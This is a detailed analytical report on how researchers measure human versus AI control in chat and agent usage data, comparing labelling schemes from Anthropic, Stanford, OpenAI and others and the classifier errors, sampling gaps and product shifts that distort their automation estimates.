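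The two teams also filtered their conversations differently. Anthropic's method keeps only those that might involve an occupational task, while the Stanford team applied its agency question to the whole sample. On a separate question about stakes, the Stanford classifier found no actionable task in 34% of conversations, a category that includes casual chat and simple questions. Yet only about 2% of conversations lacked an agency rating, so tens of thousands must have been rated for who was leading the task even though they were also classified as having no task. Leaving those conversations out could raise the AI-led share from 18% to at most 27%, which would happen if none of them was AI-led.

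With both adjustments, the comparison is 32% against at most 27%. They could therefore explain most of the gap, though only under generous assumptions.

Requests that hand over a whole task in one message probably matter too. Anthropic counts them as directive, however much detail they contain. On the Stanford scale, the same request can be H4 if the AI couldn't have done the task without that detail. This seems to happen often in the Stanford data. Users requested the entire output at once in 41% of conversations, and Shao and colleagues say that the prevailing approach is "autonomous delegation rather than step-by-step management". Since only 18% of conversations were classified as AI-led, at least 23% must have been all-at-once requests that were not. The same sample can therefore support the claim that people mostly lead as well as the claim that they mostly delegate.

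The difference in dates is a weaker explanation. Anthropic's augmentation share rose by only one point between November and February, so any large change would have had to happen in the following two months. Some people who used to request whole documents on the website may have switched to Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agentic products, which the Stanford sample excludes. The classifier could also matter, because a change of model moved Anthropic's figure by four points in August 2025.

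Anthropic could settle much of this by applying both sets of labels to the same conversations. Clio already cross-tabulates labels, so the results would show how many directive conversations are H4 and which H levels the feedback loop conversations receive.

### Moving the feedback loops

Researchers can get different answers even from the same labels. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used Anthropic's published data on 3,364 tasks and reported 78.7% augmentation. They counted only directive conversations (21.3% of the total) as automation and counted feedback loops (32.5%) as augmentation. Anthropic classes feedback loops as automation, which would bring the automation share to 53.8%.

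Their choice is defensible, since a person in a feedback loop stays in the conversation. But they present the result as consistent with Anthropic's original analysis and say Anthropic's research found about four times as much augmentation as automation, when the original split was 57% augmentation to 43% automation.

The result could also depend on how they weighted the tasks, which they don't specify in their description of the data and results. Suppose one task has 900 conversations, 60% of them automated, and another has 100, 20% of them automated. The automation rate is 56% if every conversation counts equally, but 40% if the two tasks do.

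The 32.5% share for feedback loops is odd, because it is more than double the roughly 13% in Anthropic's November figures. Weighting tasks equally would be more likely to lower the share than to raise it, because most feedback loops concern coding, which covers few of O*NET's tasks. Jadhav and Danve describe feedback loops as cases where people iteratively refine the AI's output, which sounds much more like task iteration. If they mixed up the two labels, the true share of feedback loops can be no higher than the 16.3% that their figures leave for task iteration and validation together. Automation would then be at most 37.6%, and 53.8% would be an overcorrection.

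### One conversation under every scheme

Suppose a baker pastes a year of sales figures into a chatbot and asks for a slide deck to support a loan application. In the second message, the baker asks why the deck lists the new oven as an asset. In the third, the baker says the file won't open and asks for a working one. In the fourth, the baker says the text runs off two slides and asks for a fix. The baker then sends the result to the bank.

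The labels in the table come from applying each scheme's definitions to this chat by hand. Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025) propose one of the schemes in *From Consumption to Collaboration*. It would label the user's thinking segment by segment, as "constructive" if the user asks follow-up questions, adds personal context or criticises the AI's suggestions, and as "detrimental" if the user passively accepts what the AI says. They have demonstrated the scheme on one example dialogue but have not yet validated it.

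| Scheme | Label for the baker's chat | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's five patterns | Feedback loop, so automation | Tracking who carries out the task |
| Jadhav and Danve | Feedback loop, so augmentation | Separating one-shot delegation from everything else |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Three messages Doing, one Asking | Seeing whether people want outputs or advice |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Goal: financing a business. AI actions: preparing a presentation, explaining accounts, fixing a file | Linking AI use to the occupations that do such work |
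| Shao and colleagues | H2 or H4 | Comparing human control across types of task |
| Holstein and colleagues | Constructive for the question about the oven, probably detrimental for the two error reports | Finding where in a chat a person stops thinking |

The chat could get either of two labels on the Human Agency Scale because the baker's part in the work was small but essential. A classifier would choose H2 if it focused on the four short messages, or H4 if it focused on the sales figures, which the deck could not have been made without. For someone studying the baker's skills, the question about the oven may be the most important moment in the chat, but neither Anthropic's single label nor the agency rating shows it. Someone studying jobs would learn more from Microsoft's list of AI actions, which covers work that a designer, an accountant and a computer technician might otherwise have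 done.

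## Errors and gaps in conversation data

Even after researchers settle on a set of labels, their percentages can be wrong because classifiers make mistakes, samples leave out many conversations, and people move their work from one product to another. Some of these problems can shift the automation share by more than it has changed since Anthropic began measuring it.

### Wrong labels

Handa and colleagues had human raters check the collaboration pattern that the classifier assigned to each of 150 conversations. The raters judged the assigned pattern to be the best of the five in 136 conversations (90.7%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%.

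That interval applies to ordinary use only if the 150 conversations are typical, and they may not be. All of them came from users who had sent feedback to Anthropic, because its privacy policy lets staff read those conversations for research. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations probably differ from typical use, but they thought public datasets would be worse. The raters also assessed labels the classifier had already chosen. People often accept a reasonable suggestion, so raters who labelled the conversations from scratch might have agreed with the classifier less often.

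The effect on the automation share depends on which mistakes the classifier makes. Its sensitivity is the share of truly automated conversations that it labels as automation, and its specificity is the share of truly augmented conversations that it labels as augmentation. If the true automation share is *p*, then

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the automation that the classifier catches, and the second is the augmentation that it mistakes for automation. Solving for *p* gives

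*p* = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 43% that Handa and colleagues observed, the correction could go either way:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True automation share |
|---|---|---|
| 90.7% | 90.7% | 41% |
| 95% | 86% | 36% |
| 86% | 95% | 47% |

All three rows are consistent with the hand check, because in each one the classifier classifies about nine in ten conversations correctly. But augmentation leads by 28 percentage points in the second row and by only six in the third. A bigger sample wouldn't narrow this range, because with a million conversations the random sampling error is already only about a tenth of a percentage point.

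The table probably overstates the problem, because some labeling mistakes don't change whether a conversation counts as automation or augmentation. A directive conversation that the classifier labels as a feedback loop, for example, still counts as automation. If half of the 14 wrong labels were like this, sensitivity and specificity would both be about 95%, and the true share would be 42%. However, Handa and colleagues don't break the errors down by pattern, and one easily confused pair, task iteration (augmentation) and feedback loop (automation), falls in different categories.

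Labelling errors also affect trends. If sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90.7%, a true rise of ten points is measured as a rise of about eight. When Anthropic switches to a new classifier, the error rates can change, which can create an apparent trend even if usage stays the same. Two of its models differed by four points on the same conversations from August 2025. If the true share of automation was 41%, this difference would arise if one model mislabelled 9% of augmented conversations as automation and the other mislabelled 16%. A hand check of 150 conversations is too small to detect such a difference in error rates reliably.

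A single label also fits some conversations badly. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic as of May 2026. A teacher might work through a lesson plan with Claude and then ask it to fill in a form, but the whole conversation is labeled with one pattern.

### Wrong tasks

The task labels also contain errors. In a similar check of 150 conversations, raters judged whether each label was acceptable, which is an easier standard than whether it was the best one. They accepted 95.3% of labels at the top of the task tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of individual O\*NET statements.

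Misfiled conversations make tasks' automation rates look more alike than they are. Suppose people automate a task 80% of the time, but 14% of the conversations filed under it belong to other tasks, which people automate 43% of the time. The published rate for the task will be about 75%.

Handa and colleagues tried a second way of assigning tasks, in which they grouped similar conversations and then matched each group to an O\*NET statement. The two methods agreed closely on how much use each broad occupational category accounted for, with a correlation of at least 0.95. The correlation fell as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. The researchers partly attribute the disagreement to O\*NET, which lists nearly identical tasks separately, such as troubleshooting a network and doing the first steps of debugging. The second method also used a different sample, without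 the filter for occupational tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Surveys of workers give another reason to doubt the task labels. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites a finding by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher that the top 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of AI use in chat data but only 19% in a survey. They attribute the gap to the step that matches conversations to tasks, which assigns too many conversations to generic tasks. It seems unlikely that workers misremember their AI use badly enough to explain a threefold difference.

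These errors should have little effect on the overall automation share, which doesn't depend on the task each conversation is assigned to. They are more likely to distort comparisons that adjust for tasks, such as the one between countries.

### The wording of the question

Shao and colleagues, the Stanford team that produced the Human Agency Scale results, wrote 17 questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. They tested each question on ten WildChat conversations that they had labelled by hand. At first, Claude's answers matched their labels 56% of the time. They sharpened the definitions and tried again until agreement reached 100%.

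Most of that improvement may be real, since vague definitions are a common cause of disagreement. But the team revised the questions to fit those same ten conversations, so the 100% figure doesn't estimate accuracy on new ones. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be weak evidence, because a classifier that is right 74% of the time gets all ten right about once in twenty attempts.

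The team also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. They measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are equally common. The question about how users engage with Claude's output scored 0.80, for example. This test can identify questions that get the same answer for nearly every conversation, but a high score doesn't show that the answers are right, because a classifier that picked labels at random would score close to 1.

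It did lead to one useful change. The team added a sixth point to three of the numerical scales to stop the model from defaulting to 3, the middle of a five-point scale. If a classifier picks the middle when it has little evidence, the average score partly reflects the design of the scale. The main result on human agency doesn't seem to have this problem, since most conversations were rated H4 and few were rated H3.

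All three outside teams in Anthropic's pilot programme tested their questions on WildChat, because they could read its conversations and check the answers. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than the Claude data, and according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), its chats were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are much older models. A definition of "the human leads" that works for someone directing a short story may not work for someone drafting a contract.

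Anthropic removed one question from the University of Oxford team's results because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Its guidance for the teams uses a hypothetical question about each user's attitude to running to show how this can happen. Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because they seem to prefer sitting down.

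The wording of the filter also affects which conversations are counted. Anthropic's filter is broad enough to include a conversation about planning a week of family dinners. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which uses WildChat, counts only requests "related to work, professional tasks, or career activities", which would probably exclude the same conversation. If people delegate dinner plans more readily than work reports, the two filters will give different automation shares for the same chats.

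### Conversations left out of the sample

The AI Observatory, an independent project, shows how much a filter of this kind can remove. Eileen Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that Anka Reuel, Shayne Longpre and their colleagues pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. About 5,000 people had agreed to share these conversations, which took place between 2023 and 2025 with 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

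MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), summarising Guo's article, reports that the team reproduced Anthropic's work filter and found it would exclude 48% of the conversations. Health or relationships came up in 44.2% of the excluded conversations, compared with 31.2% in Anthropic's analysis. The gap was wider for harassment and hate (27.5% against 5.66%) and sexual content (16.7% against 2.4%).

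Many of these exclusions are reasonable for a study of work, since sexual roleplay, for example, is little use for estimating demand for workers. Guo treats the 48% as a difference in scope. But the filter is poorly suited to questions about human control, because an index of occupational tasks could entirely miss people who hand over personal decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot every evening whether to leave their partner, and does what it recommends, may be handing over more important decisions than someone who delegates a spreadsheet.

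Leaving out half the conversations can also change the overall split. Suppose people automate 45% of the conversations that pass the filter. If they automate 20% of the 48% that the filter removes, the automated share of all conversations is 33%. If they automate 60% of the removed conversations, the share is 52%. These numbers are not estimates for Claude.ai, because its mix of chats differs from the Observatory's and the filter may remove much more or much less there.

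The Observatory has its own selection problems. People may be unwilling to donate their most sensitive chats, and users were recruited in different ways across the seven datasets. Its sample is also much smaller than the million conversations that Anthropic typically analyses. The Observatory is better suited to showing how the choice of method changes results than to estimating how people use AI in general.

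Users brought different work to different models, with more coding on Claude, more homework on ChatGPT, more roleplay on Gemini, and more news and politics on Grok. The split between augmentation and substitution measured on one company's product may therefore not hold for another's, even with the same classifier. Within WildChat, conversations also grew longer between 2023 and 2025 and included more small talk, which the researchers interpret as growing use for companionship. A longer chat therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user is working more closely with the AI.

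For privacy, Anthropic also drops tasks that appear in too few conversations or accounts. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* calculates that the January 2026 release covers only 17.2% of O\*NET tasks. The other 82.8% include both tasks that nobody does with Claude and tasks that a few people do, so a task with 14 conversations looks the same as a task with none. Dropping rare tasks hardly affects the overall split, because they contribute few conversations, but it could hide the first signs of AI use in a small occupation.

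Employers' accounts are also missing, because Handa and colleagues and the outside teams in the pilot all left out Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. An employer that reorganises its office around AI is likely to buy one of these plans, so the chat data may miss some of the workplaces where substitution is furthest along.

### Work that moves between products

The automation share can fall on every product while people delegate exactly as before. Suppose people do 30 coding tasks and 50 other tasks in a chat product, and 20 tasks through an API. They automate 80% of the coding tasks, 30% of the other chat tasks and 90% of the API tasks. Then they move 20 coding tasks, 16 of them automated, from chat to the API without changing how they do them. The automation share falls from 49% to 38% in chat and from 90% to 85% in the API, but stays at 57% overall.

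| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks in chat | 30, of which 24 automated | 10, of which 8 automated |
| Other tasks in chat | 50, of which 15 automated | 50, of which 15 automated |
| **Automation share in chat** | **49%** | **38%** |
| Original API tasks | 20, of which 18 automated | 20, of which 18 automated |
| Coding tasks moved to the API | none | 20, of which 16 automated |
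| **Automation share on the API** | **90%** | **85%** |
| **Automation share overall** | **57%** | **57%** |

When coding tasks move from chat to the API, the automated share falls in both, because these tasks are more automated than the average chat task but less automated than the average API task. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. In medicine, it occurs when better scans lead doctors to reclassify patients from one disease stage to another, and survival seems to improve in both stages.

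The overall share would show what had happened, but researchers can't calculate it from Anthropic's samples alone, because Anthropic draws a million records each from Claude.ai and the API regardless of how much traffic each has. Someone who averaged the two shares in the example would see automation fall from 69% to 62%.

A single Claude Code job also counts as many API records. If each of the 20 coding tasks became ten calls, and every call kept the original job's label, the API's share would be 81%. The overall share would rise from 57% to 72%, again with no change in how anyone worked.

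Something similar may have happened in February 2026, when both Claude.ai and the API looked less automated than three months earlier. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had grown by 14% on the API and shrunk by 18% on Claude.ai.

The invented case could explain what happened in February, but nobody has shown that it does, and two details fit it badly. First, Anthropic describes the coding that left Claude.ai as augmentative. If people automated coding less than other chat tasks, losing it would have made Claude.ai look more automated. Second, augmentation on the API rises in the invented case by as much as automation falls, but in February it rose only slightly, which fits better with Claude Code calls that the classifier could not categorise.

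Researchers could test the explanation by holding the mix of tasks constant, much as inflation is measured with a fixed basket of goods. They would weight each task's automation rate in a later sample by that task's share of an earlier one. In the invented case, the weighted rate for chat stays at 49%, because people still automate 80% of coding and 30% of everything else. Errors in the task labels would make the result less accurate, and the method would miss changes within a task, such as beginners replacing professionals.

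### What happens outside the chat

Suppose three people each paste a restaurant menu into Claude, ask for a French translation, and leave when they get it. One is a translator who spends the next hour revising it. The other two own restaurants. Without Claude, one would have paid a translator and the other would have left the menu in English.

All three conversations are directive, so they all count as automation. But the translator has used Claude for a first draft and still does skilled work. The first owner has replaced a translator, while the second has gained a translation without taking work from anyone. The three records could be identical word for word, so improving the classifier would not distinguish them.

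The records don't show the user's occupation, what they did with the output, or what they would have done without AI. Users may edit the output outside the conversation, which would make the true share of augmentation higher than the published one. The published share could also be too high. For example, a conversation in which a manager goes through five drafts with Claude counts as augmentation, even if the manager used to give that work to a human assistant.

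Shao and colleagues tried to classify what users do with Claude's output. Adapting it was the most common use, at 46% for the lowest-stakes tasks and as much as 60% for more consequential ones. Unchanged use fell from 21% at the lowest stakes to 13% at the highest. The researchers suspect that the true figures for unchanged use are lower, because people may edit the text later. If the user writes nothing after receiving the output, the transcript looks the same whether they rewrote the text, sent it without reading it or threw it away, so the classification is a guess.

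One task can also be spread over several conversations, because some users who dislike an answer start again in a new chat. Shao and colleagues could count restarts only within the same chat, and acknowledge that their figure of 0.8% may be too low. Someone who corrects a draft twice in one chat will probably be counted under task iteration. If they instead open a new chat with a better request each time, the same work may be counted as three directive conversations.

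Researchers can fill some of these gaps by surveying people about what their job is and who used to do the work. Anthropic has linked a survey to usage records, which shows that a company can combine the two sources. People are less reliable at imagining what they would have done without AI, and experiments answer that question better.

### Who controls the data

AI companies hold nearly all the records and decide which results to publish. OpenAI Signals, a public data programme, provides regular summaries of ChatGPT use but no messages. Reuel told Guo that there is "no independent source to corroborate" what the companies report. According to MINT Research, Anthropic responded that its reports follow the particular questions of its research teams and that independent research matters.

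The pilot programme partly addresses this criticism. From February 2026, Anthropic worked with the Stanford team, a psychology lab at Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each chose its own research questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work for user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but the teams could publish findings that made the company look bad.

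Anthropic still had a good deal of control. It chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about which data to share. It also asked the teams to correct some of their descriptions of its methods. In each study, it removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended categories, mostly descriptions of how users got around safeguards, and told the researchers why. These cuts are too small to overturn findings such as the human leading in 72% of conversations. Any bias is more likely to come from the questions that nobody asked.

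None of the three projects repeats Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation, so that figure still has no outside check. METR did check Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would take without AI, and found that they correlated with the times developers had actually taken in an earlier study. A similar test of the automation share would require people to report what they did with Claude's output, so that researchers could compare their accounts with the labels.

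The privacy protections make other checks difficult. Outside researchers saw no raw conversations, and they could not keep revising their questions the way Anthropic's staff do, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Each study also drew its own random sample. This makes it harder to identify anyone by combining studies, but prevents researchers from comparing two teams' labels on the same conversations or following the same users over time. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy assessment before allowing either. It is still deciding whether it can expand the programme, which was slow and expensive to run.

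## Measuring how much work people hand to AI agents

Labels designed for chats rely on the back-and-forth between a person and a model to show who did the work, but an agent session may contain very little back-and-forth. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, but each prompt set off around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100.

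Suppose an analyst asks an agent to build a sales forecast from five years of records, which would have taken the analyst a day. The analyst then makes three small requests, to change the colours of a chart, correct a heading and round the figures. Anthropic's chat classifier labels a session by its most frequent pattern, so it would probably label this one "task iteration". That counts as augmentation, even though the agent did a day's work in response to one message. Real sessions often begin with a large request followed by smaller ones. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of work for an experienced person.

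In API data, where every call is a separate record, the forecast might instead appear as 40 records, most of which the classifier would label directive or fail to classify. Depending on the product, one day's work could count as one augmented conversation or as dozens of automated records.

Sorting use by product measures delegation only roughly. In one week of June 2026, the model used an external tool in 60.3% of Codex turns, but also in 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

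### Rating the AI's autonomy

In January 2026, Anthropic introduced a rating of how much Claude decides on its own, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). This autonomy rating and the automation share can rank products in opposite orders. In November 2025, Appel and colleagues found far more automation on the API than on Claude.ai, but Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average. Businesses use the API for many narrow tasks, such as categorizing an email, that they delegate completely but that require little decision-making. The two measures can also move in opposite directions over time. Between November and February, Anthropic recorded a small rise in augmentation on Claude.ai and a rise in autonomy.

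In June, Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat products (including Cowork) and found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher. Such a gap can arise because people use the products for different tasks, or because they leave more of the same task to the AI. Suppose chat users request equal numbers of translations, which score 2, and websites, which score 4, so chat averages 3. Claude Code would average 3.5 if each task scored the same as in chat but three quarters of requests were for websites. It would also average 3.5 if its users requested equal numbers of each but their websites scored 5.

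Anthropic attributed about two thirds of the real gap between Claude Code and chat, or roughly 0.25 points, to people delegating more in Claude Code for the same kind of output. Blog posts are the clearest case, taking 13 rounds in chat and a single prompt in Claude Code. The rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 output types shown.

Claude Code users also choose stronger models. Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class at the time, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat conversations. But a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations with the mid-range Sonnet models, so model choice can't explain the whole gap, though differences between the people using each product might. Someone who opens Claude Code to write a blog post may already have a style guide and a folder of notes for the agent to read, and would perhaps need only one prompt in chat too. The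 comparison therefore doesn't show that moving a given person from chat to Claude Code would make them delegate more.

It is also hard to say how large a difference 0.37 points is. In November, the average on Claude.ai was 3.4, while software development and personal life management both scored about 3.5. Appel and colleagues compared their new classifiers with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of transcripts and claim only that the ratings are directionally accurate. A higher average is evidence of more delegation, but nobody can convert it into hours of work or a number of decisions.

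### Run time, approvals and interruptions

Claude Code also records what people do while the agent works, such as when they stop it, and researchers can count these events without having a model interpret the transcript. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used three kinds of these records.

The first measure is turn duration, the time from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled and people came back from holiday, perhaps with more tightly defined work.

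Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, and infers that people were using more of the autonomy that existing models could already handle. That is plausible, but users may also switch to new models gradually, which would smooth out the models' effect. Duration is also an ambiguous measure. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and splitting the job among subagents shortens it further, so turns can get shorter while people delegate more.

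The second trace is automatic approval. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The third trace, interruptions, also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users, so the increase in automatic approval may not mean that people stop supervising as they get used to the tool.

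Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve each step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, while people who have turned on automatic approval have to interrupt if the agent goes wrong. A user who clicks "approve" 40 times without reading is supervising less than one who lets the agent run and watches what it does. A measure that treats automatic approval as giving up oversight would rank these two users in the wrong order.

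The change in approval settings probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. Suppose users interrupt a fixed share of turns under each setting, and sessions have the same number of turns under both. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns under automatic approval and only 1% otherwise, which is a very large difference. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or because they notice mistakes sooner.

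These experienced users may have differed from lighter users from the start. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. In chat, unlike in the approval data, longer-standing users delegated less than newer ones.

Not every interruption is an act of oversight. When Claude classified the reasons, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A turn without an interruption is even harder to interpret, because the user may have followed every step or not been watching at all.

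Claude sometimes stops to ask the user a question, so people can also make decisions without interrupting it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches. If developers trained an agent to ask fewer questions, people would make fewer decisions even if their own habits stayed the same.

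For agents that other companies build on the API, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, such as one file edit or one message. It used Claude to classify 998,481 of them and found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These percentages are upper bounds, since manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. They also give most weight to agents that take many steps, so an agent that edits 200 files under a programmer's supervision counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single unsupervised email to a customer.

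### Who makes which decisions

The study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions measures more directly who makes the decisions. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session, labels each one as planning or execution, and attributes it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. In the sales forecast, the analyst might decide to predict monthly revenue for each shop, while the agent chooses the programming language and how to handle missing months.

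On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

This is the agent measure most informative about control, because it distinguishes a person who delegates only the labour from one who also delegates the goal. But the percentages weight all decisions of the same kind equally, even though some matter much more than others. For example, filling in missing months with zeros is an execution decision that could ruin the forecast. The two percentages also can't be averaged to give the user's overall share, because a session may contain more decisions of one kind than the other. If a session contains ten execution decisions for every planning decision, a user with the average shares makes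 only about a quarter of all decisions.

It is difficult to check the labels for who made each decision, because there is no automatic record of this. Anthropic also warns that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer. It could check its labels for the type of work, and automatic records showed code changes in over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are presumably where people decide least.

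In the same study, users with more expertise delegated more work per prompt, which is a reason not to treat heavy delegation as a sign of weakness. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on five levels. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Some of this gap reflects differences in what experts work on. After controls for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up in expertise was still associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert. A measure that treated more actions per prompt as a loss of control would therefore rate experts as having the least control.

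Experts also got better results. Sessions rated novice reached "verified success" 15% of the time, versus 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved code change. When a session ran into trouble, novices failed and left without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Part of this relationship may come from the way Anthropic measured it. The expertise rating depends partly on what users ask Claude to verify, and users who ask for tests are more likely to leave a passing test in the transcript as evidence of success. Managers had a slightly higher success rate than software engineers, perhaps also because of the measurement, since they may be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted. Still, the results fit the idea that knowing what to ask for lets people delegate more.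 Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise shrinks, which would indicate that models had begun to provide the judgement that users now provide.

### The size of delegated jobs

OpenAI's study of Codex is the main evidence from another developer. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual users made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6% over the same period.

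These shares can rise just because people use Codex more often. If every request has the same chance *p* of being worth at least eight hours, and a user makes *n* requests in a month, then

share of users with at least one such request = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* fixed, 2.8 times as many requests per user would produce the whole increase at the one-hour threshold, while the increase at eight hours would require about 14 times as many. Growth in use could plausibly explain much of the one-hour increase but is less likely to explain the eight-hour increase, so people probably did start to delegate larger jobs. The share of requests over each threshold would measure this better than the share of users.

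The data come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their conversations. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises readers to treat the estimated times as directional. A long estimate also doesn't mean that the agent took a day's work from someone. For example, more than a quarter of what OpenAI's own business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, which many of them could not have done before.

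Johnston and colleagues also compared individual customers, customers with business accounts and OpenAI's staff. "Skills" in the table are saved instructions that let an agent repeat a type of job.

| Measure, June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
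| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

A 63.3% share of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, doesn't mean that organisations delegate 63.3% of their AI-assisted work. A small group can produce most of the tokens. Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers at customer organisations generated, but for the average engineer the figure was 26.8%, because many didn't use Codex at all. Agents also write a lot of text that no one asked to see, including commands and intermediate reasoning.

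OpenAI has published two very different figures for how many people run several agents at once. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports the company's early June statement that over 60% of users ran more than one task at the same time at some point in the day. Johnston and colleagues found that only about a third of customers did so at any point during a week that same month. If both figures covered the same users and used the same definition, the weekly figure could not be lower than the daily one. Johnston and colleagues counted only agents in separate threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds, which may be stricter than the company's definition.

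At OpenAI, the median employee who used Codex on 11 June ran agents for a total of 2.5 hours that day. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day, which is possible only with several agents working at once. Johnston and colleagues call the company unrepresentative because its staff get unlimited use, training and encouragement from management. They think it may show how others will work once limits on use and a lack of training or encouragement no longer hold them back.

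There is less research on other agents. Johnston and colleagues cite a study by Perplexity, an AI search company, which compared similar tasks on its search product and its more autonomous agent. The agent did substantially more of the work, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. They also cite SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions from open-source developers, in which users often corrected the agent. Because the sessions are public, they would be good for testing whether classifiers attribute decisions correctly.

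### Agent hours and hiring at Anthropic

A company can combine usage logs with personnel records to see more of what happens around a session. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Their other data included staff surveys, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, according to a Chinese news summary, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

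Their headline measure divides the hours that agents work by the hours that employees work. By August 2026 the ratio was 6 to 1 for interactive agents, which employees direct themselves. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), puts this ratio at 19 to 1 in the research organisation and reports that interactive sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Anyone who repeats this measure elsewhere will have to exclude waiting time, because six hours of open sessions would contain only about 1.2 hours of work.

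Even excluding time spent waiting, an agent hour does not equal an employee hour. An engineer might have five agents try different fixes for a bug and discard four of them, which adds agent hours without replacing anyone. A faster model would do the same work in fewer hours and so lower the ratio. The ratio is better evidence of how much activity each employee has to supervise than of how much labour the agents have replaced.

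Wilmers and colleagues measure that burden more directly, as the time an employee would need to read everything their agents write. For non-technical staff, this was half the working week. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the calculation starts from the average number of tokens per session. At 240 words a minute, for example, 20 hours of reading would cover 288,000 words.

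People can supervise an agent well without reading all of its output, since a programmer can run tests and an accountant can check totals. But once reading it all would take longer than the whole week, some output must go unread, and people have to rely on tests, summaries or other agents. Employees are already adapting by building tools to monitor their agents. According to the Korean summary, work managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of the total.

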